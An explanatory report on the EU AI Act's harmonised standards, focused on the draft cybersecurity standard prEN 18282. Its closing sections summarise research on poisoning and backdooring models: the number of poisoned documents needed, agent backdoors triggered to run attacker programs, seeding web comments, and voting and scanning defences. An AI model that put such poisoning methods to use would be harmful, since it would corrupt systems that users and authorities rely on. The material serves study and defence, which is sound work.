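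A manufacturer can design its product to avoid the restrictions on passwords and parental control. For example, a baby monitor that forces its owner to set a password keeps the presumption on that point. No design choice restores the presumption for the update criteria in Part 3, so the manufacturer has to prove conformity on that point in another way. According to CAICT's *The European Commission has incorporated EN 18031 into the harmonized standard*, a notice from a Chinese research institute, manufacturers who meet the standards and the restrictions can declare conformity themselves, while others need a certificate from a notified body.

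A similar restriction might have harsher consequences under the AI Act. When the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, Article 43(1) requires an outside assessment of the restricted part. Read literally, this applies even to a provider whose design satisfies the Commission's condition. Suppose the Commission cited the invented standard on condition that providers test patterns from at least three sources. A face-identification company that tested patterns from five sources would still need an outside assessment for that clause.

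The precedent shows that the Commission is willing to cite a security standard only in part when some of its options leave a known risk unaddressed. But a careful reader could find all of these flaws in the text; anyone can see, for example, that a product without a password is open to whoever picks it up. Checking an AI security standard in the same way would miss some of its most serious weaknesses, because a defence against adversarial examples can look reasonable on paper and fail the first time a skilled attacker tests it.

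### How a presumption can end

After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it considers that a standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. Under Article 11 of the standardisation regulation, the objector must give the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission consults a committee or other experts, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. It may also ask the standards body to revise the standard.

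Objections can also be raised before a standard is cited, and preventing a presumption of conformity can be easier than removing one later. The Commission decides whether to cite a standard under the advisory procedure, in which it must consider the opinion of a committee of member states but can depart from it. To restrict or withdraw an existing citation, it must use the examination procedure, in which the committee can block the decision.

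Companies, researchers and people harmed by an AI system cannot lodge a formal objection to a harmonised standard. A researcher who defeats a compliant face-identification system would have to persuade a government, the European Parliament or a market surveillance authority to act.

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority that has reason to think an AI system presents a risk evaluates that system. If the system fails the Act's requirements, the authority can order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. When it reports the case to the Commission and the other member states, the authority can attribute the failure to shortcomings in a harmonised standard. If the Commission agrees, Article 81 requires it to start the procedure for formal objections.

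In the face-identification example, because 120 of 200 people escaped a match in the trials, the authority could order the company to fix its system, and the Commission could later restrict the citation of clause 8 for every provider. Even if the system complied with the Act, Article 82 would let the authority require measures against a remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The weakness of this arrangement is that it can be slow, because Article 11 gives the Commission no deadline for deciding on an objection. Until it decides, other providers can continue to rely on the clause, so new products could enter the market with a presumption of conformity that the authorities already know to be doubtful. This matters more for a standard on attacks, which people keep improving, than for one on a material such as gravel, whose chemistry stays the same.

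### Standards as part of EU law

Private organisations write harmonised standards, but in *James Elliott* the CJEU held that a cited standard "forms part of EU law". The court reasoned that authorities use the standard's provisions to decide whether the presumption applies. It added that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors work on the standard, which has legal effects only after citation. The CJEU can therefore interpret a cited standard when a national court asks it to. If the company and an authority disagreed about whether clause 8 required tests with the newest methods, judges could decide what the clause means.

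In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the CJEU annulled the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit organisations copies of four harmonised standards, including standards on toy safety. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they form part of EU law. It based that interest on the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance.

Legal scholar Olia Kanevskaia calls the decision a landmark in *Is it really all about the money?*. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC read it more narrowly. In *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), they accepted that the public interest requires disclosure but stressed that the judgment leaves their copyright intact. Access on request is also more limited than free publication for everyone.

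Access to a cited standard lets researchers check whether its tests would catch the attacks they know about, and civil-society groups can take the results to a government or the Parliament. Attackers can read the standard too, but a defence is weak if it works only while they do not know how the provider tested it.

*James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org* did not decide what happens if a cited standard proves technically inadequate. The first concerned interpretation and contracts, and the second concerned access to documents. *Legal Opinion on the European System of Harmonised Standards* (2024) finds that the EU is not directly liable for harm caused by the standards themselves. It treats liability for the Commission's own conduct as a separate question, including its conduct in assessing and citing a standard and deciding on formal objections.

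These rules may change before the high-risk requirements apply. The Commission planned to propose a revision of Regulation 1025/2012, which covers formal objections, at the end of the third quarter of 2026, according to *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, a notice from KAN, a German organisation for occupational safety in standardisation. The revision would be part of a "European Product Act" that would also change the EU's general framework for product law and its market surveillance regulation, which sets the general rules for how authorities check products on sale.

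## The draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282

CEN and CENELEC opened their draft cybersecurity standard for comment in May 2026, three years after the Commission first asked for one. The draft's structure closely follows the third sentence of Article 15(5), with a clause for every attack and every verb in that sentence. Readers have to pay to see the requirements, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how demanding they are.

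### Two requests and a late draft

The Commission issued its first request for AI standards, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. On cybersecurity, it asked for organisational and technical solutions that would make AI systems resilient to malicious third parties, including people who poison training data or design adversarial examples.

The legal requirements then expanded while the standards bodies were working. In the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, the sentence on AI-specific attacks listed data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and required measures to "prevent and control for" them. The final Act added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks to the list, and also required measures to "detect", "respond to" and "resolve" attacks. A standard that pairs every threat with every kind of measure would have needed six pairs under the proposal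 but needs 25 under the Act.

In 2025 the Commission repealed M/593 and issued a new request, M/613, to match the final Act. M/613 also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on their progress and on how well small companies and civil society can take part, according to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman.

Working Group 5 of the joint committee JTC 21 became responsible for the cybersecurity standard. The project began on 2 October 2024, about 16 months after the first request, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The enquiry was due by 27 August 2025 but began on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the draft, also titled *Artificial intelligence*. By then, CEN and CENELEC had also missed the Commission's April and August 2025 deadlines for the finished standards.

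The Commission had already seen problems in February 2025, when about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. They mainly criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope. The Commission's summary gives no findings for individual drafts, so it is unclear how far the criticism applied to the cybersecurity text, which was then only a few months old.

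### The shortcuts of October 2025

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two exceptional measures that the two organisations' technical boards took in mid-October 2025 in response to the delays. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if its enquiry ends positively. They aimed to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026.

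The announcement does not name the six drafts. prEN 18282 was an obvious candidate because its enquiry was already overdue, but that does not prove that the small group wrote it.

Normally, a committee revises a draft in response to the enquiry comments, and the national standards bodies then vote on the revised text. If CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, they will address the comments only in the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 is to begin preparing as soon as the current one is published.

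If a university laboratory showed during the enquiry that one of the draft's tests misses a well-known attack, the committee could, under the normal procedure, correct the test before publication. Under the exceptional procedure, the laboratory would have to persuade enough national bodies to reject the whole draft, or wait for the second edition. A national body that found one serious mistake in an otherwise useful draft would likewise have to choose between accepting the mistake and delaying the whole standard.

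Another objection to the small drafting group is that the working groups receive its texts "for information and final comments", so experts who expected to write a standard review it instead. CEN and CENELEC reply that each draft still goes through an enquiry open to all stakeholders, and that they consulted the organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in European standardisation.

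For a security standard, postponing the comments is probably the more harmful of the two measures, because people who did not design a defence are often the ones who discover how to break it. But further delay would also have drawbacks, since the duties begin in December 2027 either way.

### The enquiry and the planned publication date

National bodies collected comments for about two months. The Lithuanian Standards Board's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists an enquiry period from 15 May to 14 July 2026, and the German enquiry ended a day later. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the enquiry's result by early December 2026.

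In June 2026, the iTeh catalogue listed 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, slightly later than the boards had intended. The standard could meet that date if the enquiry result is positive, because no formal vote would follow, but a negative result would almost certainly delay it.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, gives some idea of how long citation might take. CEN and CENELEC were about to open its enquiry in the autumn of 2025, and the Commission announced its citation about a year later. If the cybersecurity standard moves at the same pace, the Commission would cite it around May 2027, roughly seven months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. This is only one precedent, though, and a standard on how a company organises its work may be easier to assess than one on resisting attacks.

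### The Ombudsman's inquiry into transparency

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, issued the statement *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) on 27 November after a 14-month inquiry. The complaint came from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, which argued that standards with legal effect should not emerge from a closed process that large companies dominate. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

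European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the adoption of harmonised standards* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and she made several suggestions. These came more than four months after the comment period on prEN 18282 had closed, so they can have little effect on its first edition.

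The legal dispute is about the stage at which the public interest in disclosing a standard begins. The Commission argues that the public interest the CJEU recognised in *Public.Resource.Org* does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. It also argues that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out that the court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process.

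The makeup of JTC 21, which writes the standards, is disputed. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, or 55 per cent together. Civil society made up 9 per cent. The Commission relies on a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

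How consultants were classified might explain much of the difference. If the 24 consultants were counted as independents, the industry share in Corporate Europe Observatory's figures would fall from 55 to 38 per cent. The difference could also arise because some groups were more likely to answer the questionnaire. Outsiders cannot check, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

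Working Group 5's minutes may be more useful than its members' names for assessing the cybersecurity standard. If the group considered a demanding test and then dropped it, the published standard would not show whether it had a good reason, such as unreliable results, or dropped the test because too many existing products would have failed it.

The Commission also sees only part of the drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. Five are from the unit that supervises the AI Act, and the other two, including one from the unit for cybersecurity and digital privacy policy, are less active.

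### What the draft covers

The opening pages of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), are free to read. They contain the introduction, the scope, part of the definitions and a contents list, which gives the headings and starting pages of clauses 5 to 12. The text of these clauses, which contains the requirements and begins on page 17, is available only to buyers. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the draft at prices from 149.80 euros.

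The scope repeats much of Article 15(5), with two notable additions. First, it covers "organizational and technical solutions", whereas Article 15(5) mentions only technical ones. This could help close that gap in the Act. But the annex on organisational controls is "informative", which in standards means it contains no requirements, and its title calls the controls "recommended".

The other, more ambitious addition is a commitment in the scope to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given goal related to a vulnerability. DIN's earlier summary of the project did not include this commitment. The drafters may have added it because the Commission wanted more precise requirements, although neither has confirmed this.

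Objective criteria would limit providers' freedom to choose their own indicators and thresholds, and would help the standard pass the Commission's review. The Commission plans to use a checklist, which says that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. An official can apply much of this checklist by reading the standard. None of the criteria the Commission described to the Ombudsman involves trying the tests on a real system.

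The scope's wording also ties the criteria to individual solutions and goals. This is a limitation because two measures might each meet their own criterion and still fail together against an attacker who knows about both. The contents list includes a clause on "composite and red-team testing" (11.8), in which testers would presumably attack the system as a whole, but it is not public whether the criteria apply to the results.

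### From circumstances to risks

Clause 5 sets out a general framework. Under clauses 6 to 9, the provider then determines the relevant circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities, identifies threats, and determines which risks matter, in that order. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, and a threat is something that could exploit it.

The company in the face-identification example could apply these steps to the pre-trained component that it downloaded:

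- **Circumstances (clause 6).** The police use the system to find wanted people in recorded footage. The assets that need protection include the downloaded component.
- **Vulnerabilities (clause 7).** A pre-trained component can contain a hidden reaction that ordinary accuracy tests never trigger.
- **Threats (clause 8).** An intruder on the supplier's servers could plant such a reaction to a printed symbol.
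- **Risks (clause 9).** A wanted person who wears the symbol might escape a match. The company estimates how likely and how serious this is, then decides whether it can accept the risk.

The headings support this sequence, but the details of the example are invented. The company would not have to work out the list of AI-specific assets for itself, because the draft provides one in Annex D. This annex is "normative", meaning that it forms part of the requirements.

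The definitions reveal a possible problem with the last step. The draft takes its definition of a cybersecurity risk, a potential for "loss or disruption", from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A note adds that threats may "cause harm to an organization". The AI Act, by contrast, addresses harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the face-identification system misses a wanted person, a member of the public may be in danger even if the company that sold the system loses nothing.

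The introduction mentions such harms, and the definitions also include the AI Act's broader concept of risk. The main question is which concept clause 9 uses. The Commission is likely to look closely at this, because it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly for its different understanding of risk.

The draft also carries over the Act's uncertainty about who counts as an attacker. Its introduction refers to "unauthorized third parties", while its definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties". However, the introduction adds that the appropriate level of protection takes "foreseeable misuse" into account, which favours the broad reading that attackers can include authorised users.

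### Five threats and five kinds of measure

Clause 10 is the longest part of the draft. For each of the five threats in Article 15(5), it has separate subclauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the threat.

| Threat | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10.1.1 | 10.1.2 | 10.1.3 | 10.1.4 | 10.1.5 |
| Model poisoning | 10.2.1 | 10.2.2 | 10.2.3 | 10.2.4 | 10.2.5 |
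| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | 10.3.2 | 10.3.3 | 10.3.4 | 10.3.5 | 10.3.6 |
| Confidentiality attacks | 10.4.1 | 10.4.2 | 10.4.3 | 10.4.4 | 10.4.5 |
| Model flaws | 10.5.1 | 10.5.2 | 10.5.3 | 10.5.4 | 10.5.5 |

Clause 10.3.1 contains general provisions on adversarial attacks. The contents list in DIN's copy omits this clause, so the numbers in that row are one lower there. Clause 10.6 separately covers threats related to generative AI, including large language models, and is not divided into the same five parts.

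The freely available definitions cover two of the verbs. To "detect" is to identify that an attack has occurred or been attempted. To "control" is to limit, contain or manage the consequences of attacks over time, so that the system can keep operating at an acceptable level of risk. Controlling therefore includes preparing for attacks that the other measures fail to stop.

Under the row on model poisoning, the face-identification company could try to prevent tampering by accepting a component only with a valid digital signature, which shows that nobody has altered the file since the supplier signed it. This would not help if the intruder altered the component before it was signed, so the company would also need ways to detect tampering. For example, it could show the model faces beside many printed symbols and look for sudden changes in its output, but there are so many possible symbols that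 it could easily miss the one that triggers the change.

If the company found a hidden reaction, it could respond by telling the police to stop using the affected version and return to an earlier one. It could resolve the problem by obtaining a clean component and retraining the model. To control for tampering it had not found, it could run a second model, built from another supplier's component, and ask an officer to review every case where the two disagree.

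These measures are examples, and the draft may require others or leave the choice to the provider. Clause 10 is about 12 pages long, or roughly half a page for each pair of threat and measure. That is enough to state what a provider has to achieve, but hardly enough to specify techniques in detail.

Clause 11 covers testing in just over three pages. It has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and the exploitation of models or algorithms. It also covers when in the life cycle to test, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria (11.9). Clause 12 calls for documentation of each earlier step, from the circumstances to the measures and tests, and of the instructions for use. An authority that doubted the face-identification system could use this record to see which threats the company had considered and where it had decided to do nothing.

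### The four principles of interpretation

The introduction requires readers to interpret and apply the draft according to four principles:

1. The document applies to high-risk AI systems, and providers of other systems can use it too.
2. It deals with AI-specific cybersecurity risks and complements other measures. It does not replace requirements on matters such as data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights.
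3. Techniques are not equally mature or available for every system. Where one is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can apply alternative measures if it can justify them in the technical documentation.
4. Nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. The document describes measures for appropriate resilience and gives no guarantee against all possible attacks.

The third principle could have the greatest practical effect. If the finished standard called for inspecting a pre-trained component's training data, and the face-identification company's supplier refused to share that data, the company could instead test the component for hidden reactions and explain why in its documentation. This seems sensible, because a rule without exceptions would force the company either to give up the component or to carry out an inspection it could not do properly.

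But the principle also lets the provider judge first what is reasonably attainable. A company might reject a technique because it is expensive or lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, and describe either reason as a practical obstacle. Providers of recruitment software use internal control, so no outside assessor would read their justification before sale. If the alternative counts as following the standard, the system could receive a presumption of conformity based on a measure that no standards committee examined.

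The Commission might object to an open-ended option to substitute other measures, as it did to some of the options in the radio-equipment standards. This option gives providers even more freedom than those did, and it fits poorly with a checklist that warns against arbitrary choices. The drafters could reduce the problem by requiring the alternative to achieve the same result as the original measure on the same test. They may already have done so in the clauses available for purchase.

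The principles appear in the introduction. Under the drafting rules that CEN and CENELEC share with the international standards bodies, an introduction gives background and contains no requirements. A provider could argue that the third principle allows it to depart from a clause, and an authority could answer that an introduction cannot override the clause. Since a cited standard forms part of EU law, the CJEU might have to decide. Moving the principle into a numbered clause would avoid the dispute.

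The fourth principle is easier to defend because it is consistent with the Act and accurately reflects the state of the technology. Under this principle, a claim of conformity would be modest. A provider that follows the finished standard could say that it had taken suitable measures against known kinds of attack, but not that its system would withstand new kinds.

### Conventional cybersecurity and other documents

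The draft's introduction excludes conventional cybersecurity, such as the protection of servers, networks and ordinary software. Requirements for conventional cybersecurity "remain applicable but are outside the scope of this document". DIN's earlier project summary contained a similar exclusion, but the current scope clause does not. A reader who looked only at that clause might think the draft covers all of a high-risk system's cybersecurity.

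An attacker can often choose between the two kinds of weakness. A wanted person could wear patterned glasses to avoid a match, or pay somebody to break into the police database and delete their entry from the watchlist. Both attacks prevent a match, but the draft covers only the first. The Act is broader, since the first sentence of Article 15(5) does not distinguish between kinds of vulnerability, and under recital 76 providers should take the underlying IT infrastructure into account as appropriate. A company that followed the draft completely would still have to show by other means that the watchlist database is secure.

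Some of the measures in clause 10 also fall on both sides of the boundary. Checking a digital signature is an ordinary security practice that software companies have used for decades, yet it is one of the most useful precautions against a tampered component. Strictly excluding ordinary practices would remove it from the row on model poisoning.

Annex ZA, which matches the draft's clauses to the Act's requirements, should show how much of Article 15(5) the drafters aim to cover. It is three pages long, so it could be fairly detailed. If it listed all of Article 15(5) as covered without mentioning the exclusion, the Commission would have reason to cite the standard with a restriction.

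The draft also has no normative references, which would make other documents, or parts of them, binding on anyone who follows the standard. A provider can therefore find all the requirements in one place and does not need to buy other standards to understand them. This also avoids one of the problems with the radio-equipment standards, which referred to documents from national standards organisations.

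The disadvantage is that the draft cannot rely on detailed test methods published elsewhere. It takes its definition of data poisoning from a draft international standard on AI security, ISO/IEC 27090, but this does not make anything in that document a requirement. Any test method providers must follow therefore has to appear in the draft itself, and clause 11 has little room for one.

### The companion standards

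According to its introduction, prEN 18282 is meant for use together with the other harmonised standards for the Act. In JTC 21's work programme, accuracy and robustness belong to the second part of the prEN 18229 series, and logging, transparency and human oversight to the first. The four closest companions would divide the work on the face-identification system roughly like this:

| Document | Subject | Example from the face-identification system |
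|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Who in the company decides that a new version is ready for sale |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Whether the remaining risk of a missed match is acceptable |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | What the system records, and how an officer checks a match |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | How often the system fails because of fog or a different camera |

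According to its introduction, prEN 18282 helps providers identify AI-specific risks to consider within their overall risk management process, and does not establish a separate risk management system. Clause 9.3 connects the acceptance of cybersecurity risks to that overall process. A weak rule on acceptable risk in prEN 18228, the risk management standard, could therefore undermine a strong cybersecurity standard. Working Group 2 is responsible for risk management, so different people write the two documents.

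Accuracy and robustness raise the opposite problem, because the same failure can fall under either the robustness standard or the cybersecurity standard, depending on whether somebody caused it deliberately. If the robustness standard covered only natural changes such as fog, and the cybersecurity standard covered only patterns that an attacker has computed, neither would require a test with thick glasses frames, which a wanted person with no technical knowledge could buy in an ordinary shop.

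The drafters have at least considered such gaps. Annex A of prEN 18282 has a section on the interaction with other standards, and Annex C lists related standards. But both annexes are informative, so neither can require a provider to test for a hazard that the requirements in both standards omit.

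## Poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained models

Clauses 10.1 and 10.2 of the draft standard cover data poisoning and model poisoning. Both attacks can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that ordinary tests do not reveal. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant one in a language model. The available methods for inspecting a finished model miss some backdoors, so a provider also needs to know where its data and components came from.

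### How poisoning works

Training reduces a model's error on its examples, whoever supplied them. An attacker who controls some of the examples can choose them so that reducing the error also produces the behaviour the attacker wants. In the face-identification example, the people in the 100 doctored photographs have little in common except the glasses, so the easiest way for the model to identify them all as one person is to react to the glasses.

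Some attackers only want to make a model worse. They might attach wrong names to thousands of photographs, so that the system makes more mistakes with everyone. The company would probably notice this when it measured accuracy. A backdoor is harder to notice, because it changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, such as the glasses.

CEN-CENELEC's draft defines data poisoning more broadly than the Act does. Article 15(5) and the draft's scope clause mention only the training dataset, but the draft's definition also includes "poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes". Inference means running the finished model, and retrieval means looking up stored records while it runs. Under this definition, somebody who swaps a wanted person's watchlist photograph for a stranger's has poisoned the system's data, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.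 This threat is real, but the main protection against it is control over who can edit the watchlist, which is conventional cybersecurity and therefore excluded from the draft.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and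 then gibberish. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They taught a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

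A standard that limited poisoned data to a fixed percentage would therefore be too lenient for large datasets. Even a limit of 0.01 per cent would allow all 100 doctored photographs in the face-identification company's 1,000,000 images.

The figure of 250 may not apply to other models or attacks. The experiments used language models and a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, so the number for a face-identification model could be quite different. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also found that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that developers normally do before release. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, additional clean training gradually weakened the backdoor.

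### Whether a backdoor survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more harmful backdoor would survive further training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a request mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name.

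The backdoor survived all the clean training. The largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test requests, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols inserted into the agent's task, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5 per cent. The poisoned models almost never issued the command without a trigger. Before the clean training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned model, so capability tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

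However, this attack used far more than 250 poisoned documents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the training data contained roughly 500,000. With 2,500, the rare-string trigger still worked on 1.4 per cent of requests, though Hu and colleagues measured this in a single training run. A complicated behaviour that has to survive later training may require more poisoned data.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in training data. Comments appeared on 3.4 per cent of the sampled pages. About 72 per cent of the comments inserted into copies of such pages survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the pages then passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13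 per cent, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting, although they simulated the attack without posting on real websites.

Graf and colleagues' own poison made models favour one brand over another, but the effect mostly faded after clean fine-tuning. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the shift towards the favoured brand fell from 19.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Larger models kept less of the shift than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite relationship with size. The form of the poison might explain the difference. Graf and colleagues used questions followed by the desired answer, while Hu and colleagues' most successful poison stated the trigger and the resulting command as a fact in ordinary prose. When Hu and colleagues used sample conversations instead, the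 92.7 per cent fell to 3.2 per cent. But this explanation is uncertain, because the two studies also planted different behaviours and measured success differently.

Fine-tuning a downloaded component on clean data may remove a backdoor, but providers cannot rely on it to do so.

### A guarantee from voting

Some defences against data poisoning come with a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and takes a vote among the models. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part using only the image and its label, so adding an image cannot move the others. One inserted image can therefore change only one model's vote.

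Suppose the face-identification company divides its 1,000,000 images into 250 parts of about 4,000 each. It trains one model on each part, and each model compares a face from a security camera with the watchlist and votes for an entry or for "no match". For one face, 170 models vote for the same entry, 60 vote for "no match" and 20 are split among other entries.

In the worst case, each inserted image takes a vote from the leading answer and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The number of insertions that the result is certain to withstand is therefore:

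(170 − 60) / 2 = 55

After 55 such changes, both answers would have 115 votes. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the answers, so the guarantee covers 55 changes if the leading answer comes first in that order and 54 if it does not. Fifty-five images are 0.0055 per cent of the training data. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so the vote is certain to withstand only 27 altered images.

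The guarantee holds whatever the inserted images look like and however clever the attacker is. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. But the guarantee applies to one answer at a time. Another face might get 130 votes against 110, and the guarantee for that answer would run out at 10 inserted images. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the answer is correct, since 170 models can agree on the wrong person.

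The attack uses 100 doctored photographs, more than the 55 that the guarantee covers. The vote would be certain to withstand them only if the leading answer had a margin of about 200 votes, such as 220 to 20. The attack might still fail with a smaller margin. If the photographs were spread over many parts, each model would train on only one or two of them and might not learn to react to the glasses.

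*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) found that voting among models can work much better in practice than the guarantee suggests. Its experiments manipulated 10 per cent of the data used to fine-tune a small language model, in an attack built around a chosen name or topic. When the name was Starbucks, the attack succeeded 24.3 per cent of the time against a single model and 1.56 per cent of the time against a vote of 20 models. These results are useful evidence only about the attack tested.

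The main disadvantage is lower accuracy, because each model learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 training images.

| Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood (median) | Total training time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | About 75 minutes |
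| 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | About 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None | About 300 minutes |

The median is the number of changes at which half of the test images still have a correct, guaranteed answer. With 1,000 parts, the vote is right less than half the time even without an attack, so there is no median. More parts can therefore make the guarantee worse. Results were much better on simpler images. With 1,200 parts, the vote recognised 95.85 per cent of handwritten digits and withstood a median of 448 changes.

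Using the system also takes more computation, since all 250 models have to process every face. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtained stronger guarantees from fewer parts by examining the individual models more closely, but only against attackers who change labels but not images. Defences against general poisoning may not have much room to improve. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

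Levine and Feizi's guarantee covers a limited number of changes to the training images, and it assumes that the training procedure, including any pre-trained component, is sound. If the company starts all 250 models from the same downloaded component, an intruder who tampers with it can affect every vote at once. The company could avoid this by training the models from scratch, but each would then have only about 4,000 images to learn from.

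### Scanning a pre-trained component

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two ways a downloaded model can be dangerous. Its files may contain malicious code that runs when somebody loads the model, and ordinary malware scanners look for such code. An attacker may also have trained a backdoor into the model's parameters, which contain no code for a malware scanner to find.

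Microsoft built a scanner to detect backdoors in pre-trained language models. It relies on three tendencies of backdoored models. They often reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples when prompted in a certain way, they focus on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the input, and they often react to incomplete versions of the trigger. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, searches it for possible triggers and ranks them.

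In tests with fixed-output backdoors, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These are good results, but the scanner missed 12 per cent of the poisoned models, and 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. The true rate could be as high as 20 per cent. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Microsoft has not tested it on models that process images, so the face-identification company could not simply apply it to its component.

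Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs that their own backdoored model had memorised its poisoned training data, so Microsoft's scanner would have difficulty detecting the backdoor. Their alternative is to take a second model that they assume is clean, train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, and then look for prompts on which the two still differ. Because the ordinary prompts do not include the trigger, the clean model never learns to imitate the backdoor.

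The method requires no knowledge of the trigger, and it also picks up prompts that merely resemble it. For one backdoor, which responded to enthusiasm about Harry Potter, the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order averages 0.01. For another, which required both a claim to work for the government and a question about policy, the score was 0.32. A company also needs a suitable clean model for comparison, and may be unable to prove that the model is clean.

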